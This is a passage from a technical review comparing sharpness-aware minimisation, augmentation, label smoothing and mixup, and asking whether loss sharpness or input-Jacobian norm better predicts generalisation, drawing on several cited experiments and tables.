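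The results don't show which method reduces the Jacobian most at equal strength, because α, β, p and ρ have no common unit. The ranges also differ in how far they go beyond normal practice. SAM's strongest setting was four times the usual default, label smoothing's was about eight times the common value of 0.1, and augmentation's was p = 1, its normal setting. Label smoothing's near-zero Jacobian may therefore be due more to the range of α than to the method.

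It would be fairer to compare the methods' Jacobian norms at strengths that give the same validation accuracy, or to tune each method for accuracy and compare the best setting of each. MacDonald and colleagues did neither, because they were testing whether the Jacobian links sharpness to generalisation, not trying to recommend a regulariser.

Every method trained for 90 epochs, but SAM computes two gradients per step and the others compute one. The SAM networks therefore used about as many gradients as 180 epochs of ordinary training. Training the other networks for longer could have changed their results, for better or worse, because the Jacobian norm and λmax keep changing as a network fits its data more closely.

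Both networks are small convolutional classifiers, and all the datasets contain 32 × 32 photographs. The experiment includes no transformers, even though SAM's effect on λmax varied greatly between architectures on ImageNet. It also includes no combinations of methods, so it doesn't show whether SAM still lowers the Jacobian norm in a network that already trains with crops and flips.

MacDonald and colleagues released the first version of their paper in May 2023 and the fourth that September. Nobody seems to have repeated the full four-way comparison since. *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration* (Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszar, 2024) also varied explicit regularisation and compared several measures of flatness. None of these measures correlated positively with generalisation or with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The correlation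 was often negative, and well-calibrated models typically had sharper minima than the baselines. One possible reason is that the curvature of cross-entropy vanishes when predictions become overconfident.

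## Do other measurements agree that only SAM flattens the loss?

Other studies mostly agree about λmax but not about other kinds of sharpness. In a vision transformer, SAM cut λmax by a factor of 35, while strong augmentation more than doubled it. Yet both made the loss much less sensitive to random weight changes. One large experiment found that SAM usually left the loss sharper than ordinary training did. The most likely explanation is that the experiment's sharpness measures approach zero when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, as the unregularised networks did.

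### Strong augmentation lowers average sharpness but not λmax

Chen and colleagues extended their ImageNet comparison of SAM and ordinary training to a ViT-B/16 trained with strong augmentation. They combined mixup with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations and colour changes. For the other networks, they used only random crops and flips.

Strong augmentation raised λmax from 739 to 1,659, whereas SAM lowered it to 21. But adding Gaussian noise to the weights raised the loss by only 0.38 after strong augmentation, compared with 6.01 after ordinary training and 0.14 after SAM. The noise raised the ordinary network's loss to 6.66, close to the 6.91 of a network that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability.

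These results are compatible because one very steep direction among 87 million can double λmax while barely changing the average. Chen and colleagues suggest that augmentation smooths the loss only along the directions that the altered images induce, while SAM targets the worst direction.

How closely each network fits its data could also affect λmax. Chen and colleagues varied weight decay, which makes it possible to compare networks with similar training losses:

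| Weight decay | Training loss, ordinary | λmax, ordinary | Training loss, SAM | λmax, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 507.4 | 0.69 | 13.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 738.8 | 0.82 | 20.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 1,548.9 | 0.85 | 26.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 2,251.7 | 0.95 | 45.5 |

At a weight decay of 0.5, the two networks fitted the data about equally well, but λmax was 49 times lower with SAM. A difference in fit therefore can't explain SAM's effect on λmax in this transformer.

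Strong augmentation may have raised λmax only by making the data harder to fit. The augmented network had a training loss of 0.85 and a λmax of 1,659. Ordinary networks with losses of 0.77 and 0.98 had λmax values of 1,549 and 2,252, so the augmented network's λmax was about the same as that of an ordinary network with the same loss. Augmentation did affect average sharpness, though, since noise pushed the loss of those two ordinary networks above 7.

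The augmented run also used a weight decay of 0.1 and a third of the usual peak learning rate. In ordinary training, runs with less weight decay had a lower λmax, so the change in weight decay is unlikely to have caused the increase. The lower learning rate might have contributed, because smaller steps can remain stable in sharper regions.

Chen and colleagues also tested the networks on equal blends of two training images. After ordinary training, the prediction matched neither image's label 57.9% of the time, compared with 39.6% with SAM and 21.4% with strong augmentation. SAM improved the predictions even though, unlike mixup, it does not train on blended images.

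Chen and colleagues report accuracy for SAM combined with strong augmentation, but they do not report curvature. The combination reached 81.5% on ImageNet, compared with 79.9% for SAM alone and 79.6% for augmentation alone. The best perturbation radius fell from 0.2 to 0.05 when they added augmentation. With ResNet-152, the combination scored 78.9%, slightly below the 79.3% of SAM alone.

### Do augmented images need to be close to the originals?

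Yoo and Yoon argue that an augmentation flattens the loss if it can produce every small change to an image. By their weight-input duality, low loss for all input changes up to length γ guarantees low loss for weight changes up to γ·σmin(J_x)/σmax(J_w), where J_x and J_w are the Jacobians with respect to inputs and weights.

On CIFAR-100, they measured the two singular values as 0.20 and 52.56. With these values, an augmentation that covered every input change up to length 0.5 would guarantee flatness only for weight changes up to length 0.0019, about 1/26 of SAM's default radius. They also prove that the least flat perfect fit to augmented data is at least as flat as the least flat perfect fit to the original data. This gives no useful guarantee for ReLU networks, because the rescaling of Dinh and colleagues can make a perfect fit to either dataset arbitrarily sharp.

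Yoo and Yoon compare five augmentations with ordinary training, using weight decay in every run. AugMix and PixMix blend several pictures into the original, RandAugment applies random operations, and DeepAug and StyleAug use neural networks to redraw the image.

They chose measures of sharpness over a finite distance and deliberately left out λmax and the Hessian trace, which describe the loss at a single point. Lower values mean a flatter loss on all three of their measures:

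- The PAC-Bayes measure is 1/σ, where σ is the largest standard deviation of weight noise that changes the loss by no more than a set tolerance.
- The noise loss is the average loss after adding Gaussian noise to the weights.
- ε-sharpness is a worst-case measure of how easily a weight change raises the loss by more than ε.

These are the results for a wide residual network on the CIFAR datasets, with the three values in that order:

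| Training | CIFAR-100 images within distance 0.5 of the original | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 166.7 / 1.01 / 10.28 | 179.9 / 2.37 / 8.98 |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 116.7 / 0.52 / 7.42 | 155.7 / 1.87 / 8.35 |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 113.7 / 0.46 / 7.32 | 151.2 / 1.67 / 7.95 |
| PixMix | 0.12% | 105.3 / 0.37 / 9.19 | 136.1 / 1.40 / 8.00 |
| DeepAug | 0.01% | 66.9 / 0.71 / 11.13 | 71.6 / 2.38 / 13.49 |
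| StyleAug | 0% | 122.8 / 1.14 / 19.84 | 135.5 / 3.39 / 42.82 |

AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix flattened the loss on every measure. Yoo and Yoon conclude that DeepAug and StyleAug failed to do so because they produce almost no images near the original. But whether they failed depends on the measure, because the PAC-Bayes value fell for both methods and was lowest for DeepAug. StyleAug's high noise loss on CIFAR-100 may partly reflect a poor fit to ordinary photographs, because its test accuracy was only 38.8%, compared with 64.8% for ordinary training.

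PixMix is a problem for their explanation because it lowered the noise loss more than any other method did, yet produced almost no images near the originals. Only 0.11% of its images were within distance 0.01 of the original, and these were nearly exact copies. Widening the distance to 0.5 raised the share only to 0.12%.

They repeated the measurements with a ResNet18 on two larger datasets. One of these, TinyImageNet, has 200 classes of small photographs. The measurements on it used looser tolerances, so values can be compared only within a column.

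| Training | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 138.0 / 1.91 / 1.46 | 481.9 / 0.36 / 47.70 |
| AugMix | 114.0 / 1.10 / 0.64 | 481.9 / 0.35 / 45.68 |
| RandAugment | 124.8 / 1.10 / 0.77 | 470.8 / 0.40 / 46.82 |
| PixMix | 114.0 / 1.05 / 0.55 | 405.5 / 0.35 / 40.76 |
| DeepAug | 138.0 / 1.53 / 0.56 | 405.5 / 0.44 / 44.13 |
| StyleAug | 97.1 / 1.47 / 1.95 | 694.4 / 3.39 / 211.67 |

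On ImageNet, DeepAug produced about as many nearby images as AugMix, and training with it gave lower ε-sharpness than ordinary training. This fits the explanation, but most of the ImageNet differences are small, and DeepAug and RandAugment both raised the noise loss.

Adversarial training more directly tests whether keeping the loss low around every image also flattens the loss around the weights. It made the loss sharper on all three measures on CIFAR-100, where ε-sharpness rose from 8.98 to 20.81, and on two of the three on CIFAR-10. Making a network more stable to input changes therefore does not reliably make it more stable to weight changes. Yoo and Yoon suggest that adversarial training finds minima that are flat only over a short distance.

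Yoo and Yoon found that some augmentations flatten the loss over a finite distance, even by a worst-case measure, so the claim that only SAM flattens the loss is too broad. Their results don't contradict MacDonald and colleagues' finding that augmentation does not lower λmax, because the two studies measured different quantities under different augmentations.

### An experiment in which SAM made the loss sharper

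The most serious challenge comes from Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. They trained networks with and without SAM in three settings: no other regulariser, crops and flips, and weight decay. They ran each of the six combinations ten times, using the same ten sets of initial weights and the same data order for every combination. SAM used the default radius of 0.05.

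They measured sharpness in three ways, and again lower means flatter. The Fisher-Rao norm multiplies the gradient of each example's loss by the weights. Relative flatness combines the curvature of the loss in the final layer with the size of that layer's weights. Both are designed to stay the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the function. The third measure, which they call SAM-sharpness, averages the absolute change in loss at 100 random points very close to the trained weights. Despite its name, it differs from the worst-case quantity that SAM tries to reduce.

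The table shows the mean results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The training accuracies come from adding the reported generalisation gap to the test accuracy.

| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm | SAM-sharpness | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 100% | 0.032 | 0.000014 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.107 | 0.000058 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 3.94 | 0.191 | 2,903 |
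| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 5.57 | 0.130 | 4,971 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.065 | 0.000034 | 60 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.127 | 0.000087 | 89 |

The baseline was the flattest network on every measure and the least accurate. SAM increased sharpness in eight of the nine comparisons, all except SAM-sharpness with augmentation. Its effects on the Fisher-Rao norm and relative flatness are clearly larger than the variation between runs, but SAM-sharpness varied a lot from run to run, so its differences are less certain. The sharpest networks were also more robust and better calibrated. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 58.6% for the baseline to 71.4% for augmentation with SAM, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 18.6 to 1.4 percentage points. The results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

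Results were less consistent on TinyImageNet, where the ResNet18 started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. SAM lowered the Fisher-Rao norm in all three settings: from 0.479 to 0.427 without another regulariser, from 25.9 to 25.2 with augmentation and from 0.998 to 0.736 with weight decay. SAM-sharpness fell in the first two settings but rose from 0.00023 to 0.00038 with weight decay. Relative flatness needed too much memory to compute. The most accurate network used weight decay and SAM, and it was far flatter than either augmented network.

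Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that SAM protects against certain local weight changes but can still lead to sharper minima overall. They argue that regularised networks learn more complex functions, which need sharper minima.

### A near-perfect fit looks flat

A simpler explanation is that all three measures shrink towards zero as the training loss does. When the network predicts an example's label with complete confidence, the gradient of that example's loss vanishes, so the example adds nothing to the Fisher-Rao norm. The curvature of cross-entropy also vanishes, and relative flatness vanishes with it. SAM-sharpness takes the absolute value of each change in loss, so increases and decreases don't cancel. At such a short distance, it mostly reflects the length of the gradient.

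Small differences in confidence have a large effect on the Fisher-Rao norm. For a two-class ReLU network without biases, each example's contribution to the norm depends on f·(1 − p), where f is the logit and p is the probability of the correct class. This product is 0.046 when p is 0.99 and 0.007 when p is 0.999. A network with p = 0.99 on every training example would therefore look almost seven times as sharp by this quantity as one with p = 0.999, even though both would have perfect training accuracy.

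Mason-Williams and colleagues' results for different values of ρ fit this explanation well:

| ρ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| 0.0025 | 100% | 73.3% | 0.023 | 22 |
| 0.005 | 100% | 74.2% | 0.082 | 58 |
| 0.025 | 100% | 77.4% | 0.065 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 83.5% | 8.71 | 4,876 |
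| 0.5 | 65% | 62.9% | 14.77 | 4,156 |

When SAM's radius ρ increased from 0.05 to 0.25, the Fisher-Rao norm rose 81-fold and the network no longer fit every training image. The norm changed much less at smaller radii, and the smallest radius gave a flatter loss than the baseline. SAM usually ends with a higher training loss than ordinary training, so even the threefold rise in the norm at the default radius may reflect less confident predictions.

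If the explanation is right, SAM should also look flatter when it improves the fit. This happened when Mason-Williams and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01. Training accuracy with augmentation was then 99.7%, and adding SAM raised it to 100%. The Fisher-Rao norm fell from 2.39 to 1.17, SAM-sharpness from 0.109 to 0.023 and relative flatness from 1,605 to 1,173. All three also fell when they used batches of 128 instead of 256. These networks reached 93% test accuracy, so they are closer to normal practice than the main experiment's baseline, which reached 72%.

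The pattern has exceptions. On CIFAR-100 with augmentation, SAM raised the Fisher-Rao norm from 3.59 to 4.18, although training accuracy hardly changed. On TinyImageNet with augmentation, SAM lowered both the norm and training accuracy. Fit is therefore unlikely to explain all the differences, but it can account for the largest ones.

Mason-Williams and colleagues tried to separate function complexity from fit by training a small network to approximate several mathematical functions and stopping at the same training loss. At a mean squared error of 300, the networks trained on the more complex Rosenbrock and Beale functions were sharper than those trained on the simpler ones. However, the functions have very different output ranges, so the same error doesn't mean an equally good fit. On the simplest, x² + y², a network that always outputs zero has an error of about 93. On Rosenbrock, whose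 values reach almost 25,000, an error of 300 requires a fairly close fit. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate complexity from fit, though it supports the idea that steep functions need sharper minima.

### Does weight decay explain the conflict?

MacDonald and colleagues used weight decay in their main comparison to keep λmax from vanishing, while Mason-Williams and colleagues used none in their baseline. On CIFAR-10, adding weight decay doubled the baseline's Fisher-Rao norm, but SAM roughly doubled it again, so weight decay did not reverse the result.

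This was a weak test because weight decay shrinks the weights at each step in proportion to the learning rate, which was only 0.001 in the main runs. With a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 0.0005 would shrink the weights by about 9% over the roughly 19,600 training steps if nothing else changed them. At a learning rate of 0.01, it would shrink them by about 62%. MacDonald and colleagues used learning rates of up to 1.0, so weight decay could have a much stronger effect in their runs.

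With stronger weight decay, whether SAM raised or lowered the Fisher-Rao norm depended on the network. In a VGG-19 at a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay raised the norm from 0.004 to 5.12. Adding SAM lowered it to 0.74 and reduced the other two measures as well. SAM again improved the fit, raising training accuracy from 98.8% to 100%. In ResNet18 at the same learning rate, the networks trained with and without SAM both fitted every training image, and SAM raised the norm from 0.097 to 0.446. Weight decay matters mainly because it can, but doesn't always, stop a network from fitting its data with extreme confidence.

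SAM lowered λmax by a factor of 35 to 59 in Chen and colleagues' transformers, at every strength of weight decay they tried. None of those networks had a training loss near zero. Mason-Williams and colleagues did not measure λmax for their image classifiers, so their results don't show whether SAM raised or lowered it.

### Clean or augmented images, early or late in training

The choice of images affects some sharpness measures much more than others. For the networks trained with augmentation, Mason-Williams and colleagues measured sharpness on augmented images and again on clean ones. The Fisher-Rao norm (3.94 and 3.96) and relative flatness barely changed, but SAM-sharpness fell twelvefold, from 0.191 to 0.016.

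Measuring sharpness on clean rather than augmented images reversed one trend, although Mason-Williams and colleagues say the choice didn't affect the trends. Adding SAM to augmentation lowered SAM-sharpness from 0.191 to 0.130 on augmented images but raised it from 0.016 to 0.020 on clean ones. The choice of images can't explain why augmented networks looked sharper than the baseline, since even on clean images their SAM-sharpness was over a thousand times higher than the baseline's.

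Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, argue that sharpness should be measured on augmented images and include the penalty on the weights, because training minimises that loss. MacDonald and colleagues used clean images, which gives every method the same test data. Park and Kim's approach is better for studying optimisation, but it makes augmentations harder to compare because each network has a different loss.

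Park and Kim compared weak augmentation (resizing and cropping) with a strong combination of RandAugment, random erasing, label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. They computed the five largest Hessian eigenvalues for each batch of 16 images, using a tenth of the training set. Their plots, which they give without numerical values, show that early in training strong augmentation greatly reduced the magnitude of the eigenvalues but made many of them negative.

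A negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downwards in the corresponding direction, so the weights are not at a minimum. Strong augmentation therefore made the loss less steeply curved but also less like a bowl, which Park and Kim believe makes it harder to reach a low training loss. The penalty on the weights adds the same positive constant to every eigenvalue, so it can't have produced the negative ones.

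Chen and colleagues found that strong augmentation doubled λmax, which seems to contradict this, but they measured it at the end of training. Park and Kim's augmentation included label smoothing, and MacDonald and colleagues had seen the effect of label smoothing on λmax reverse in the same way. Park and Kim also found that strong augmentation made predictions on CIFAR-100 underconfident, which could keep λmax high late in training.

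Neither experiment tests label smoothing or mixup on its own. Chen and colleagues always combined mixup with RandAugment, and Park and Kim combined label smoothing and mixup with three other methods. Yoo and Yoon's theory excludes methods that change the labels, and Mason-Williams and colleagues tested neither method. These studies therefore support MacDonald and colleagues' result for SAM and partly support it for augmentation, but they don't test whether label smoothing or mixup alone leaves λmax high.

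## Which predicts generalisation better, sharpness or Jacobian norm?

Among networks regularised in different ways, the Jacobian norm at the training points predicts the generalisation gap better than λmax does. Sharpness measured over a wider neighbourhood is also a better predictor than λmax, but the large studies have not compared it with the Jacobian norm on the same networks.

The answer affects which training method to choose. Of the four methods, only SAM reliably lowers λmax, which is an advantage only if a low λmax helps the model generalise. If generalisation depends on the Jacobian norm instead, label smoothing, data augmentation and mixup can offer much of the same benefit as SAM.

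### A bound on test error

MacDonald and colleagues prove that a small Jacobian norm can limit a network's error on new inputs. Let f be the trained network and f* the function that gives the correct output for every input, and suppose that f matches f* exactly on all N training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of training set,

average of ‖f(x) − f*(x)‖ ≤ δ · (K* + max over i of [‖J(xᵢ)‖ + Vᵢ])

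The average is over new inputs, and the other symbols are:

- δ is a distance large enough that every possible input lies within δ of some training example.
- K* is the Lipschitz constant of f*, the largest factor by which f* amplifies a change in its input.
- Vᵢ is the most that the network's Jacobian varies within distance δ of the training example xᵢ.

The proof takes a new input x and a training example xⱼ within δ of it, and splits the error into three parts:

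‖f(x) − f*(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(xⱼ)‖ + ‖f(xⱼ) − f*(xⱼ)‖ + ‖f*(xⱼ) − f*(x)‖

For the first part, the Jacobian norm along the straight line from xⱼ to x is at most ‖J(xⱼ)‖ + Vⱼ, so the output changes by at most δ(‖J(xⱼ)‖ + Vⱼ). The middle part is zero because the network fits its training data, and the last part is at most δK*. Adding the parts gives the bound.

Sharpness does not appear in it, so using the bound to explain why flat minima generalise relies on the ansatz.

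The bound improves very slowly with more data. The distance δ shrinks roughly as (log(N/ε)/N)^(1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data (the number of independent ways realistic inputs vary). If we ignore the logarithm, halving δ takes 2ᵈ times as many examples, or about a million times for d = 20. Most generalisation bounds shrink as 1/√N, so four times as many examples would halve them. MacDonald and colleagues reply that those bounds include measures of the network's complexity that are huge in deep learning, and that standard datasets have a low intrinsic dimension.

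The bound can be loose. For inputs spread evenly over a 20-dimensional unit cube, with 50,000 examples and ε = 0.05, their formula gives a δ of about 3.2, although a single ball of radius 2.24 around the centre would cover the whole cube. The bound on a classifier's average error is then at least 2.0, even though two lists of class probabilities are at most 1.41 apart.

MacDonald and colleagues did not evaluate the bound numerically. That would require an estimate of V, and they know of no work on estimating it. An experiment by Novak and colleagues suggests that V can be large. They moved the input of a trained digit classifier along an ellipse through three training images of different digits. The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each image and was higher in between, so measurements at training points alone can miss the steepest parts of the function.

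The bound also applies to outputs that match the targets, which for a classifier are the softmax probabilities, but the experiments probably plot the Jacobian of the logits. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly ½. The Jacobian norm of the probabilities is therefore at most half that of the logits, but it can be small even when the logits' Jacobian norm is large.

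### Weight decay, learning rate and batch size

The weight-decay experiment gives the clearest evidence against λmax. MacDonald and colleagues trained a ResNet18 without weight decay, and its sharpness vanished, but it had a larger generalisation gap than the sharper networks trained with weight decay. They credit Granziol's *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) with first observing that weight decay improves generalisation while leading to sharper minima. This experiment and Wen, Li and Ma's flat networks that only memorise show that low sharpness isn't sufficient for good generalisation.

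The result is weaker evidence for the Jacobian norm because, as with label smoothing, the logit Jacobian and the gap in loss both depend on the scale of the logits. Weight decay limits the size of the logits, so it would narrow the gap even if it had no effect on accuracy.

MacDonald and colleagues also trained ResNet18 and VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at constant learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, with batches of 64 to 1,024 images. They stopped each run once the training loss fell below 0.01 on CIFAR-10 or 0.02 on CIFAR-100. This makes the sharpness figures easier to compare, because a network that fits its data far more closely than the others can look flat for that reason alone.

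Higher learning rates generally lowered λmax, the Jacobian norm and the gap. At the lower learning rates, larger batches typically raised all three. These results fit the bound, but they don't show that the Jacobian norm predicts the gap better than λmax does, because the two usually rose and fell together.

The Jacobian norm failed as a predictor for ResNet18 at the highest learning rate. Larger batches lowered the norm while the generalisation gap grew, on both datasets, so it would have been a poor basis for choosing a batch size. This did not happen with VGG11. MacDonald and colleagues suggest that large batches increased V in the ResNet, making the training points a poor guide to the function elsewhere. That would reconcile the result with the bound, but they didn't measure V.

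### Large studies of sharpness

The best evidence for sharpness as a predictor comes from Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks and tested more than 40 possible predictors of the generalisation gap. Their main analysis, on CIFAR-10, covers all 2,187 combinations of seven settings with three values each. They trained every network to a cross-entropy of about 0.01 and measured the gap in classification error, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

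They scored each predictor with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if it puts every pair of networks in the right order, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it gets every pair wrong. To keep one influential setting from dominating, they calculated the correlation among networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged over all seven settings. The table also shows the scores for two individual settings, one of which is dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training.

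| Predictor | Average over seven settings | Learning rate only | Dropout only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.516 | 0.762 | 0.148 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.398 | 0.716 | −0.359 |
| Average-case sharpness | 0.360 | 0.705 | −0.076 |
| Training loss | 0.147 | 0.140 | −0.402 |
| Bound from the layers' spectral norms | −0.434 | −0.665 | −0.762 |

A correlation of 0.516 means the best sharpness measure ordered about three quarters of the pairs correctly. The true gap with random noise of two percentage points added does about as well (0.487). Sharpness predicted the effect of the learning rate much better than the effect of dropout. For dropout, plain worst-case sharpness even predicted the wrong direction, as the networks with smaller gaps tended to be sharper.

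Unlike λmax, these measures cover a finite distance and depend on mistakes instead of loss, because Jiang and colleagues looked for the largest weight change that kept the training error at or below 10%. Extreme confidence therefore can't make a network look flat in the way it does by making λmax collapse.

The failure of the spectral-norm bound is not evidence against the Jacobian norm. The bound, which is the product of the layers' spectral norms, is an upper limit on how strongly a network can respond to its input, but the actual response can be far smaller. The study's main results do not include the Jacobian norm itself.

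Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness, which layer rescaling doesn't affect, and found much weaker correlations in larger and more recent models. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative. They also tested 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds. Error on one set of unusual sentences ranged from about 45% to 95%, but its correlation with sharpness was never above 0.04.

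The ImageNet models had not fitted their training data closely, so the gradient might have dominated the sharpness measure. To rule this out, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, SAM's radius, mixup and augmentation. Among ResNets with the same mixup and augmentation settings, flatter networks had lower test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. Sharpness could therefore help in choosing a learning rate once the other regularisers were fixed, but it did not reliably indicate whether to use mixup or augmentation.

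A simple model may help explain why no single measure works everywhere. Suppose f(x) = Σ βᵢxᵢ, where each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, with suitably standardised data and suitably scaled weight changes, average-case sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ|, while worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. The sum predicts generalisation well when the true function uses few inputs, and the maximum is better suited to functions that use many. The Jacobian norm of this model is √(Σβᵢ²), a third summary of the same coefficients, so there is no reason to expect it to be best for every dataset either. *Position*, a 2025 paper, argues more broadly that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

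### Does a better sharpness measure change the answer?

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* finds that the distance over which sharpness is measured matters more than the choice between λmax and the trace. It pairs each sharpness measure with a measure of complexity, such as the size of the weights. If one network scores lower than another on both, it should have the smaller generalisation gap. The table shows how often this prediction failed for VGG13 networks without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. Both versions of sharpness are adaptive.

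| Complexity measure | Wrong predictions with λmax | Wrong predictions with finite-distance sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 59.0% | 5.6% |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | 72.2% | 6.7% |
| Size of the logits | 5.8% | 4.3% |

Finite-distance sharpness was far more useful than λmax when paired with either weight-based measure. MacDonald and colleagues compared the Jacobian norm only with λmax, so they may have tested it against a weak measure of sharpness.

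The last row supports the concern about logit scale. This experiment measured the gap in loss, and the size of the logits made even λmax look like part of a good predictor. The same effect may explain some of the logit Jacobian norm's success. In wide residual networks without batch normalisation, every pair of measures made wrong predictions more than a quarter of the time.

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose measuring how unevenly curvature is spread across directions. They take the Hessian for one layer, divide each eigenvalue by their sum to get fractions pᵢ, and define sharpness as

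−(1/(1 − a)) · log Σ pᵢᵃ

which is the negative of an information-theoretic quantity called Rényi entropy. The order a controls how much weight large eigenvalues receive.

With two equal eigenvalues, Rényi sharpness is −0.69. With eigenvalues of 9 and 1 and a = 0.5, it rises to −0.47. Eigenvalues of 900 and 100 also give −0.47, because the measure depends only on the eigenvalues' proportions. It therefore does not change under layer rescaling or a uniform collapse of the cross-entropy curvature. But a training method could also cut λmax a hundredfold without changing Rényi sharpness.

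Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on residual networks and vision transformers trained on small images, varying the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay. Its rank correlation with the generalisation gap was stronger than that of the Hessian trace, the Fisher-Rao norm, SAM's sharpness or adaptive sharpness. However, they chose the order a that gave the highest correlation, which favours their measure. They partly address this with a rule that uses the shape of the Hessian spectrum to predict whether a should be above or below 1. The rule agreed with the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. They did not vary augmentation, mixup or label smoothing, so they did not test the measure in the comparison where adaptive sharpness failed.

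### Studies of input sensitivity

Novak and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence that Jacobian norm predicts generalisation. They trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets, almost all to 100% training accuracy, and varied the width, depth, activation function, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The Frobenius norm of the softmax Jacobian rose with the generalisation gap on every dataset.

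They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Training on correct labels gave a smaller generalisation gap and a smaller Jacobian norm than training on random ones. ReLU activations, small batches and augmentation with shifted images also reduced both. In the augmentation comparison, the Jacobian norm correctly predicted the benefit of a regulariser, which sharpness often fails to do.

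However, Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian at test points, whereas MacDonald and colleagues' bound uses training points. A large softmax Jacobian at a test image partly reflects how unsure the network is about that image. This helps the Jacobian norm predict errors, but it doesn't show that a network with a small Jacobian at its training points will generalise. The images with the largest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones, as we would expect when a network is confidently wrong.

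Forouzesh and colleagues extended this work to convolutional networks and found that sensitivity to random input noise predicted test loss even when measured before training. It could therefore be used to choose between architectures with little compute. But the result also shows that part of the correlation comes from the architecture rather than from anything the network learns, so sensitivity may be of little help in choosing a regulariser.

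### From correlation to cause

Sharpness and the generalisation gap can be correlated because a training setting affects each of them separately. For example, a higher learning rate might lower sharpness and also narrow the gap, without the lower sharpness causing the narrower gap. Jiang and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much information a predictor adds about the gap once any two settings are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, their best sharpness measure scored 0.054. The true gap with noise of five percentage points scored 0.050, and training loss scored 0.004. Sharpness therefore gives some information about the gap that those settings don't, but this doesn't prove that lower sharpness causes better generalisation.

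A more direct test is to deliberately change one quantity and see whether accuracy changes. Dinh and colleagues' layer rescaling changes λmax, and scaling the last layer changes the logit Jacobian. Accuracy stays the same in both cases, so neither quantity affects accuracy on its own, though either may reflect a property of the function that does.

Training with a penalty on the Jacobian comes closer to a useful experiment, because it changes the function. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos name Sokolić and colleagues (2017) and Hoffman and colleagues (2019) as having proposed such penalties to improve robustness and generalisation. In a typical version, training minimises

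L(w) + (μ/n) · Σ ‖J(xᵢ)‖²_F

where μ sets the strength. Calculating every row of the Jacobian is expensive, so MacDonald and colleagues used a random combination of the outputs instead. This takes one extra gradient with respect to the input and, on average, gives a fixed multiple of the squared Frobenius norm.

They applied the penalty to networks trained at a small learning rate, which usually generalise worse than networks trained at a large one. Strengthening the penalty reduced both the Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap. Penalising the parameter-output Jacobian, as Lee and colleagues had done in 2023, also reduced both. Some networks still had a small Jacobian norm but a large gap, which MacDonald and colleagues again attribute to steep changes away from the training points.

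This is better evidence of causation than a correlation across learning rates, but it doesn't isolate the Jacobian, because the penalty may also have flattened the loss or shrunk the logits. Jiang and colleagues add that a penalty can fail to help even when the quantity matters, because it can make optimisation harder or duplicate a bias the optimiser already has. A quantity can also work well as a penalty but predict generalisation poorly. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* gives the example of weight decay, which often improves test performance even though the size of the weights can be a poor guide to which network generalises best.

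Karakasis and Sidiropoulos try to control the Jacobian between the training points as well. Their penalty adds up the squared Jacobian norm over a small cube around each training example, which should discourage the nearby steep changes that V measures. They designed it for models built from splines (smoothly joined pieces of polynomials), for which they can calculate the penalty exactly. In their experiments, regularisation consistently helped those models but helped neural networks less.

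## Can SAM replace the other regularisers, and what does it cost?

SAM usually works better alongside the other regularisers than in place of them. For image classifiers trained from scratch, it can match strong augmentation on accuracy, and it beats mixup when many training labels are wrong. But each step takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary step, and standard SAM makes language models slightly worse in pretraining.

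### Adding SAM to stronger augmentation

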